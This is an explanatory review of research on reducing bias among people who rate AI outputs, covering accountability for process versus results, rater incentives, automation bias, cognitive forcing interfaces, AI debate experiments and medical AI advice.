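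In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested ACH on 159 psychologists and psychology students acting as expert witnesses. Participants assessed the credibility of a child abuse allegation after receiving a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. ACH affected neither their credibility ratings nor which evidence they considered important. The comparison group also had to consider alternative explanations, as German courts require, so the trial shows only that adding ACH's table to this practice had no detectable effect.

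That habit may also cause errors. On a scale from −1 (all the chosen evidence counts against the allegation) to +1 (all of it supports the allegation), every group averaged between −0.66 and −0.94, even those working for the alleged victim. The case was deliberately ambiguous and had no correct answer, so the groups may have been justifiably cautious. In a task where most answers are correct, the same habit would lead raters to reject many correct answers.

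Doctors use a similar technique called cognitive forcing, in which a rule or checklist makes them pause before settling on a diagnosis and consider what else could explain the symptoms. Its benefit is hard to isolate when it is combined with other measures. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, cite a programme by King and colleagues that aimed to reduce prescribing errors with warnings, default settings and a checklist of reasons to consider. Any improvement could have come from the defaults. Prescribing also differs from diagnosis, where the hardest part may be thinking of the right disease, and a checklist that prompts for alternatives won't help a doctor who doesn't know that disease.

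### Whether training lasts and carries over

If a short prompt is too weak, training might turn considering the opposite into a habit. Arguing against one's first belief was the most common thinking strategy in the training studies that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed. But only five of the 32 debiasing experiments they found took place in the field.

Training seems to have a modest effect on the tasks it targets. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39). Every trial had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias, and it is uncertain whether the benefits extend beyond the classroom.

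*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviewed research on how long the benefits of bias training last and found only 12 studies that tested people at least two weeks afterwards. Most used computer games that teach players about biases through practice and feedback, and several reported benefits after 8 or 12 weeks. These games did much more than prompt players to think of an objection, so their success is little evidence of what a text field on a rating form would achieve.

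Only one of the 12 studies tested whether training changed behaviour on a different kind of task. Sellier and colleagues gave students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without telling them it was connected to their training. Students who had played a debiasing game up to 52 days earlier were 19% less likely than untrained students to choose the inferior option that the confirming evidence favoured. Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students may have learned a specific trick for testing hypotheses without getting better at making decisions in general.

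Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained 71 analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with 118 master's students. Confirmation bias fell in both groups after a single session of about 40 minutes. But no untrained group took the same tests, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. In one study that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, people who had watched an unrelated video were also less biased when tested again later.

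### Hundreds of objections a day

Participants in these experiments usually considered one or a few cases. A rater who spent one minute arguing against each of 300 outputs a day would need five hours. Under that pressure, raters would probably settle on a few stock phrases, such as "could be more concise" or "lacks context". These objections take little thought and fit almost any output, so they don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An analyst would remove them from an Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) table for the same reason.

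A platform could detect stock objections by shuffling a day's objections and asking a reviewer to match each one to its output. Objections the reviewer can't match are probably too general to be useful. Requiring more objections per output would not solve the problem, because raters who weren't trying would just add another stock phrase, and raters who tried hard to find a third flaw in a sound answer might become overconfident in it.

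Other raters may take the instruction too seriously and reject an answer because they managed to write something against it. Suppose a rater accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the instruction lowers these figures to 60% and 20% without making the rater better at telling them apart. If 270 of 300 answers are correct, the rater rejects 6 more wrong answers but also 54 more correct ones. If half are wrong, the rater rejects 30 more of each.

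Some people are already too strict before anyone asks them for objections. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people were 0.32 standard deviations better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Raters of AI outputs may instead be too lenient, especially if they have come to trust a model that is usually right. A developer could check how strict raters are on answers of known quality before adding a prompt to consider objections.

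When raters compare two answers, naming a flaw only in their favourite puts it at a disadvantage. In close pairs, where both answers have small faults, this could reverse a correct choice. Asking for the most serious flaw in each answer would be fairer, though it would take longer. Raters should also be able to write that they found none, so they don't have to invent one. The platform could save time by asking for objections only on answers where a mistake would be serious. It could also give raters enough time to check the facts, and remind them that failing to find a flaw may only mean they don't know the subject well enough.

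## Accountability for process and accountability for results

Under process accountability, a reviewer judges how a rater reached a verdict, for example which claims the rater checked, so a careful rater can pass even if the verdict was wrong. Under outcome accountability, the reviewer judges only whether the verdict was right. For a long time most judgment researchers preferred process accountability, and Lerner and Tetlock list an audience that cares more about process than results among their conditions for self-critical thought. But in a large forecasting tournament, people held accountable for results were more accurate than those held accountable for process.

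### The older case for judging the process

Some of the early support came from research on sunk costs. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to stop people from putting more money into a losing project. Three worked best: making failure less threatening, setting a minimum target and changing course if the project missed it, and evaluating people on how they decided instead of on the result. The last may work because people who answer for results feel that only a recovery can prove their first decision right, while people who answer for the process can stop and explain why.

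The finding has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records a single attempt to repeat the study, and it failed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They then tried a stronger form of accountability with more participants and again found no effect. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (2023), Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt report two further experiments in which neither kind affected loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

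Even the existence of the bias that Simonson and Staw wanted to reduce is uncertain. Staw reported in 1976 that people invest more in a failing project when they are responsible for the failure. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no such effect among 365 participants, who instead put more money into more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the effect.

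Evidence on the quality of judgments also supports process accountability. In *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people judge other people's attitudes. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), process accountability made participants' probability estimates better calibrated. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but no advice. Even crude advice may help. In an investment experiment described by the Rotterdam School of Management (RSM), a diagram of how one result leads to another strongly improved people's decisions, although it oversimplified the real relationships.

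de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the benefit depends on the task. In three studies, people made judgments from several pieces of information. When each piece contributed separately to the answer, process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability. When the meaning of one piece depended on the others, it had no such advantage. A likely reason is that people who must explain themselves look for a rule about each feature, and such rules fail when the features interact. de Langhe and colleagues also found that the effects depended on people's analytical intelligence and thinking style. The benefit on simple tasks isn't certain either, since Hoffmann and colleagues' participants gained nothing from justifying their judgments even when a simple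 rule worked well.

A rater who counts the false dates in a biography is doing the first kind of task. One who judges whether a joke belongs in a eulogy is doing the second kind, because the judgment depends on the joke, the family and the rest of the speech.

Patil and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the laboratory comparisons. Participants who were accountable for their process usually didn't know which procedures the evaluator approved of, so they had to prepare for any criticism. Participants who were accountable for results often knew the standard, such as the prediction of a statistical model. The experiments may therefore have shown the benefit of answering to an audience whose views are unknown, which Tetlock's model already predicts. Most workplaces have approved procedures, and employees can satisfy a reviewer by following them even if the procedures are poor.

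The other weakness is that process accountability often came with an interview about the participant's thinking, which may have felt respectful, whereas outcome accountability sometimes meant only a bonus. Patil and colleagues suggest that small changes in wording can matter too, such as writing "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain". A rating platform can easily use the politer wording.

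### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of accountability over a much longer period. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people could forecast the answers to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They gave their forecasts as probabilities, and could add written reasons and update the forecasts until the question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

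Everyone took a 90-minute forecasting course, which taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of accountability. They told the first group that only accuracy counted, and the second that they would judge the quality of its forecasting process. The third, the hybrid group, had a score that gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

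The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a missile test a 75% chance, and therefore gives no test a 25% chance. If the test takes place, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)², or 1.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 75% can expect an average score of 0.375 by saying so (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125). Claiming 95% to look decisive would raise the expected score to 0.455, and hedging at 50% would raise it to 0.5.

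Half of each person's process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful the person's written reasons were and how well they applied the course. About 11 people rated each set of reasons, without seeing the author's name or forecast. The other half counted behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament: how often people updated their forecasts, how many hyperlinks they included in their reasons, how often they clicked on news stories and how many substantial comments they wrote. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers had built this half of the score, but not which behaviours it counted.

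The table shows the Brier score of each group's pooled forecast, which is the average of its members' probabilities. To give a sense of scale, the third column shows what probability a forecaster would have to assign to the true answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score. The last column shows how often the written reasons led a reader to change a forecast.

| Accountability | Brier score of pooled forecast | Equivalent probability for the true answer | Reasons that changed a reader's forecast |
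|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

The outcome group's pooled forecast was clearly better than the process group's. The true difference is between 0.02 and 0.08, by a rough calculation from the reported test statistic. The difference between the groups was smaller for individual forecasters. Those in the process group were slightly less accurate by the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between forecast and result, but the difference was not reliable when the researchers used the plain distance. The two groups did about equally well on early questions, and the outcome group did better on later ones. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group throughout.

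If one group's members are individually nearly as accurate as another's but their averaged judgments are clearly worse, they probably share more errors, since averaging only cancels errors that differ. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they calculated the individual and pooled scores differently. If the explanation is right, it would matter for AI rating, where shared errors do more harm than random ones.

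### Why the outcome group did better

Chang and colleagues think that people accountable for results felt freer to try new strategies and keep the ones that worked, while the process group stayed closer to the guidelines. The difference in feedback is another possible explanation. The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened but received detailed accuracy scores only after the tournament ended. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that a single round of feedback can substantially improve calibration, so regular scores might have helped the process group too.

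The guidelines may also have been less useful than expected. In all three groups, people who reported using them more were more accurate. But among people accountable for results, those who had received the training did no better than those who hadn't (0.277 against 0.269), although it had improved accuracy in earlier years. If the training did little this time, rewarding people for following it could hardly have helped much. Forecasters in the process group were also more likely to drop out. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group.

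The tournament is weak evidence that accountability is better than none. Forecasters who were not accountable had a much worse pooled score of 0.411, but the researchers did not randomly assign them from the main pool. They recruited them through press coverage, with fewer entry requirements, and gave them no training or feedback. The comparison of trained and untrained forecasters suggests that the lack of training mattered little, but the lack of feedback and the different recruitment could each explain part of the gap.

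Process accountability, in which people expect others to judge their reasoning, did help them share what they knew. Per 1,000 readings, the process group's reasons led to 106 changed forecasts and the outcome group's to 82. In both groups, about 85% of the changes were improvements, and the changes improved accuracy by about the same amount on average. Raters who discuss difficult outputs might benefit in the same way, as long as the reasons that persuade them are usually sound.

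### Simple tasks and complex tasks

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, a 2022 meta-analysis by nursing researchers at the University of Haifa, combined nine experiments with a reported total of 1,080 participants. Participants performed only 0.09 standard deviations better under outcome accountability than under process accountability, with a 95% interval from 0.21 in favour of outcome accountability to 0.03 in favour of process accountability. Outcome accountability was better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, while process accountability was better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks.

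The pattern fits both the tournament and de Langhe and colleagues' studies, which the meta-analysis draws on, but these figures look more precise than they are. The experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain, even within each type of task. One simple correction multiplies the interval's width by the square root of Q/(k − 1), where Q measures the variation between results and k is the number of experiments. For all nine experiments, Q is 180, so the interval becomes almost five times as wide and includes a substantial advantage for either kind of accountability. For complex tasks, the corrected interval runs from no difference to one standard deviation in favour of outcome accountability. Process accountability still has the advantage on simple tasks, but that result comes from only three experiments.

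The paper also contains errors. The group sizes it lists add up to 1,362, not 1,080. It repeats the tournament's group sizes for an unrelated computer simulation, and lists one experiment as having nobody in the process group. It leaves out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's study because that study did not report the necessary figures.

Rating AI outputs is hard to classify as simple or complex. In the meta-analysis, a task counted as more complex if it had more steps, if the steps needed more coordination, or if the task changed more while people worked on it. A long legal answer may take many steps to check, but it stays the same while the rater reads it. Forecasters in the tournament had to predict world events, which change from day to day, and the outcome group's advantage grew as the tournament went on. Forecasters also learned what had happened, which raters often don't.

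### Whether higher stakes reduce bias

Outcome accountability often comes with a reward. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether a larger reward reduces bias further, using 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some could earn a standard bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, while others could earn 100 times as much, more than the typical student's monthly income.

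The students worked on four kinds of problem. One kind was questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In another, similar to the earlier example of fraudulent companies, students estimated the probability that someone who tests positive has a rare disease. In a third, they chose which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol is at least 18. The table shows how the larger bonus changed the time students spent and the share who answered correctly. The last column gives the upper end of the 95% interval for the improvement.

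| Task | Seconds per question | Correct answers | Largest plausible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious but wrong answer | 157 → 213 | 38% → 48% | 18 points |
| Rare disease, as percentages | 303 → 445 | 11% → 8% | 4 points |
| Rare disease, as counts of people | 369 → 560 | 25% → 33% | 18 points |
| Checking a rule, abstract | 175 → 227 | 19% → 14% | 3 points |
| Checking a rule, drinking age | 106 → 135 | 59% → 62% | 14 points |

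Students spent about 40% longer on average when the stakes were high, but only the improvement on questions with an intuitive but wrong answer was statistically significant. In the fourth problem, which tested anchoring, students' estimates rose by 4.9 points with the standard bonus and 5.1 with the large one for every ten points added to an arbitrary number. Enke and colleagues conclude that many of these mistakes come from not seeing how to approach a problem. Each extra minute of work was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers.

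A group of 68 experimental economists and Harvard students had expected more improvement, predicting on average that performance would rise by about a quarter between the standard and the large bonus.

The experiment offered a month's income for one right answer, which few employers would pay raters. If money alone could remove these biases, the experiment should have shown it. The bonus seems to have helped when people only needed to doubt their first idea. A bonus might also lead a rater to check a sum that looks right at a glance, but it won't give the rater knowledge they lack, such as tax law. Beck and colleagues' much smaller bonus did not make people more accurate at checking emissions figures either.

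### How people game each system

People who are paid for results can often improve the measure of those results without improving their work. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received a bonus only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers produced steady earnings growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Intelligence analysts who were accountable for accuracy could make more predictions that were easy to get right, describe wrong ones as "almost right" or withhold information from colleagues.

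A rater with a bonus for accuracy could skip difficult outputs or argue that the official answer is ambiguous. Chang and colleagues adjusted individual scores for difficulty to avoid penalising people who attempted harder questions. A platform could do the same, but it would have to know how often other raters judge each output correctly.

Process accountability can turn into ritual. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts may spend their effort on convincing superiors that they are rigorous, and that reviewers may go easy on one another. People can also use an official procedure as an excuse, saying that they followed it even when they had reason to think it would fail.

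As Tetlock and Mellers point out, accountability for either process or results may change only how strict people are. A bonus for every error that a rater catches, with no penalty for rejecting correct answers, pays the rater to reject everything. If half the answers in a test set are wrong but only a tenth are wrong in ordinary work, the test set also encourages raters to be stricter than the work requires, though less strongly.

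### Paying raters for right answers

None of these experiments involved people rating AI outputs. In the tournament, events eventually showed who had been right. A rating platform needs its own way to check ratings. It can mix in outputs of known quality or verify a sample later, for example by running a piece of code or asking a pharmacist to check an answer about a drug. A condolence letter usually has no correct rating, so the platform can only compare the rater's judgment with a reviewer's opinion, and a bonus for matching that opinion rewards raters for guessing what the reviewer likes.

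Developers may need raters least for the outputs that are easiest to verify. If a program can test whether code works, there is no need to ask a rater. Chang and colleagues similarly argue that the more precisely an organisation can state its process rules, the easier it is to hand the job to an algorithm. Developers can still use questions with known answers to find out which raters to trust on harder outputs, but only if the questions resemble those outputs, because a rater who spots every misspelt name may still miss a false claim with a convincing source.

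Luck is another difficulty. Tetlock and Mellers describe it with a formula from economics:

pay = s + b × (a + e)

Here s is the fixed salary, b is the bonus rate, a is the worker's effort and e is everything outside the worker's control. The larger e is, the more a bonus rewards luck and the more workers will prefer a fixed salary.

Luck has a large effect on the result of a short test. Suppose one rater is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and a platform pays a bonus to anyone who answers at least 16 of 20 test questions correctly. The better rater earns it 63% of the time and the weaker one 24% of the time. With 200 questions and a pass mark of 150, the figures are 97% and 7%. A platform could therefore pay for accuracy over several weeks instead of each day, although raters would wait longer for feedback.

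Telling raters the correct answer after each test question might help them as much as the money does, but revealed questions can't be reused once raters start sharing answers.

### Paying raters for agreement

Comparing raters with one another takes less work, because nobody has to know the right answer. Paying raters when they agree works reasonably well against people who click at random, but it can punish a rater who notices something the others missed.

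Suppose that on ordinary pairs of outputs, raters choose the better one 80% of the time. On some pairs, the worse output contains a convincing mistake, and only 30% choose correctly. A careful rater is right 80% of the time on both kinds. If the platform compares each choice with that of one other rater, and their errors are independent, the chance of agreement is

a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

where a is the rater's accuracy and p is the other person's.

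| Rater | Agreement on ordinary pairs | Agreement on pairs with a convincing mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 68% | 38% |
| Typical | 68% | 58% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses what most people will choose | 80% | 70% |

On pairs with a convincing mistake, a careful rater earns less than someone who chooses at random. Comparing each choice with the majority of five other raters makes this worse, because the majority is wrong 84% of the time. A rater who finds the mistake and chooses accordingly then has only a 16% chance of earning the bonus.

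On either kind of pair, raters earn the most by predicting what other raters will choose, which is the acceptability heuristic with other raters as the audience. Tetlock and Mellers mention a similar habit among fund managers, who make the same forecasts as everyone else because they believe they can't all be fired. A platform would do better to use disagreement to decide which outputs an expert should check, and to pay dissenting raters extra when the expert finds that the majority was wrong.

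### Scoring how raters work

Scoring a rater's process doesn't require knowing the right answer. A platform could record how long raters spend on an output, how many sources they open and how much they write. These figures are easy to collect, and they may well predict accuracy as long as pay doesn't depend on them. If it does, raters can raise their scores by opening sources they don't read.

The researchers in the tournament chose behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, when forecasters were not scored on process. Careful forecasters may have included more links because they had read more, and rewarding links does not make other people read more. Keeping the exact formula secret made the score harder to game but left forecasters less sure how to improve. Some forecasters made very little effort. Chang and colleagues had to exclude comments that contained only text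 from a drop-down menu, and about 60% of those comments came from one forecaster.

Raters find it harder to cheat when colleagues judge their reasons than when links are counted, but colleagues reward explanations they find useful, which may not be the most accurate ones. A platform could reduce this problem by asking for evidence hard to produce without doing the work, such as the passage in a source that contradicts the answer.

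The hybrid group's results suggest that a platform can use both kinds of accountability. Its individual members were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, and their reasons persuaded almost as many readers as the process group's. Equal weighting is only one way to combine process and outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers describe a system from banking in which traders can earn a lot from good results if they stay within set risk limits, but can lose their jobs if they make too much money by exceeding those limits. A rating platform could pay a bonus for accuracy on items with known answers only to raters who also recorded what they checked, so that someone who guessed correctly without opening the source would earn nothing extra.

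## Experiments with people who check AI outputs

In the experiments most similar to AI rating, a machine gives people an answer or advice and they decide whether to rely on it. Nobody had trained the machines in the following experiments to get past the people checking them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". Many studies report only over-reliance, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test of how well people catch AI errors must also check whether they leave correct output alone.

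### Accountability and automated aids

Some of the earliest work on over-reliance concerned aircraft cockpits. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

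On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 against 83.7).

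In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these errors. People who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid hadn't announced and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. This looks like better discrimination. Distrust of the aid could explain why they followed fewer wrong instructions, but they had to watch the gauges to notice the unannounced events.

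By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Like Kennedy's auditors, the pilots may already have been used to answering for their work.

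In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, except when they were accountable. Accountability seems to have prevented the extra errors, but the evidence is weak because each group had only about 13 students. The reported errors also don't show whether accountable students got better at spotting bad advice or just relied less on the aid.

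Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reviewed research on accountability and automation and found only two studies, the one from 2000 and Shah and Bliss's. There is still little evidence, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how much people over-rely on automation.

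Some of the over-reliance in experiments may come from participants who have no reason to check the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Paid raters fall between these two groups, because rating is their job but they may know little about the subject.

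A bonus can give people a reason to check AI outputs. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus for doing the task properly was larger. Beck and colleagues' bonus for annotators had no such benefit, but it was tiny. People who accepted wrong advice less often may also have become warier of good advice.

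### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. To help people judge AI answers, researchers have therefore borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine and built interfaces that make people think before they can accept an answer.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such interfaces. They analysed the answers of 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One interface showed the AI's suggestion only after people had committed to an answer, which they could then change. Another made them wait 30 seconds for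 the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table compares these three interfaces, taken together, with no AI and with interfaces that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
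| Same as the AI's, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing interfaces clearly reduced over-reliance, yet people were right about as often overall as those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. They must have lost accuracy on the meals that the AI got right. Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, people who saw its suggestion immediately must have been right on about 72% of those meals:

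(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing interfaces. If agreeing with the AI counts as accepting its answer, people who saw the suggestion immediately accepted 72% of right answers and 64% of wrong ones (d′ of about 0.2). With the forcing interfaces, they accepted 67% and 48% (d′ of about 0.5), and their threshold c rose from −0.47 to −0.20. People therefore became stricter. They may also have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the figures are too imprecise to be sure.

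People without an AI picked the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong. People who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's also made their first choice without its help. But the three forcing interfaces, including the one that made people commit first, averaged only 27% on these meals and did not differ significantly from one another. Many people who committed to a right answer therefore probably gave it up when the AI disagreed.

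Later studies of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people predicted whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. If reliance on biased advice didn't fall, there is no effect to explain, whether by people getting better at telling good advice from bad or by their becoming stricter about all advice.

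Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied a task closer to rating chatbot answers. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Participants first rated how ready the output was to use. Some were then asked what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan, some were asked what would happen if a crucial step changed or failed, and others were asked both questions or neither. Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. Because participants saw the output before these questions, the experiment tested the effect of reflecting on an output, not of committing to an answer before seeing it.

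Participants who were asked about assumptions missed the fewest planted errors and raised the fewest objections to sound outputs, as one would expect if they had become better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. They caught significantly more errors than the what-if group, but not significantly more than the group without a prompt. The what-if question more closely resembles considering the opposite, and participants thought it was the more helpful of the two.

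A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, complicates the result. It associated the assumptions prompt with less than half the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt. But it also estimated that people were more accurate on the outputs with planted errors, while the raw percentages show the opposite. Ghosh and colleagues may have accidentally coded mistakes as successes in this analysis, in which case it favours the assumptions prompt. Without a correction, it would be unwise to treat the analysis as evidence for or against the prompt.

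### Letting AI systems argue both sides

Raters could read objections written by an AI instead of thinking of their own, but a persuasive objection may be wrong, as with Siebert and Siebert's ready-made arguments. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

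*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help judges who lacked full access to the information answer reading comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat answering the questions directly when there was no such difference in access, though their judges were AI models.

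More recent experiments have focused on judges' existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19, about which many people had strong opinions. Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Participants picked which of two statements was true, stated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

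The table includes everyone who answered the same question before and after. The numbers of people in the last two columns come from the percentages in the paper. For the last two groups, the table shows the answers they gave before they discussed the question.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
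| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |

Carro and colleagues' main result is the statistically significant rise from 41.3% to 57.6%. Participants had to choose one of the two statements, so they could not have improved just by accepting fewer statements. However, this group started unusually low, and the other two debate groups improved less. Across all 324 people who read a debate, the rise was from 48.5% to 58.6%. By a rough calculation, the true gain is between 5 and 16 percentage points.

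The single adviser did not improve accuracy. People gave up right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. A platform that has an AI argue against whatever answer the rater has chosen risks the same result, because a rater who chose correctly would read only the case for the wrong answer, much like a participant whose adviser argued for the false statement. Showing the best case for each answer would be safer.

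Debate also raised confidence, from 58 to 68 in the group of 92, but this confidence was better justified. When Carro and colleagues combined debate groups, people whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. A platform could therefore send an expert the judgments that raters are unsure about.

Combining several people's answers helped too. When Carro and colleagues put participants who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In the group that talked to other people, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

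The rules of the debates may have made the false side easier to beat. Carro and colleagues required each debater to defend a general claim as well as the specific statement. In a debate about American aviation policy in the 1970s, for example, the debater defending the false statement also had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which its opponent could rebut by mentioning Concorde. A false claim that doesn't contradict a well-known fact would be harder to expose. Another group of 89 people answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, and their rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

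AI models don't seem to benefit from debate as reliably as people do. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A company that found debate useful for its human raters would need to test it again before using it with AI judges.

### Medical questions with an AI's analysis

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered each question and stated their confidence, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and could then change their answer. Across 939 judgments, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, people changed a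 right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases.

The benefit depended on the model. With GPT-5.1, which answered 86.7% of its questions correctly, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one in 25.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.4%. With one small model that was right only half the time, the figures were 15.1% and 6.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 93.4% of the time, no participant changed a right answer to a wrong one.

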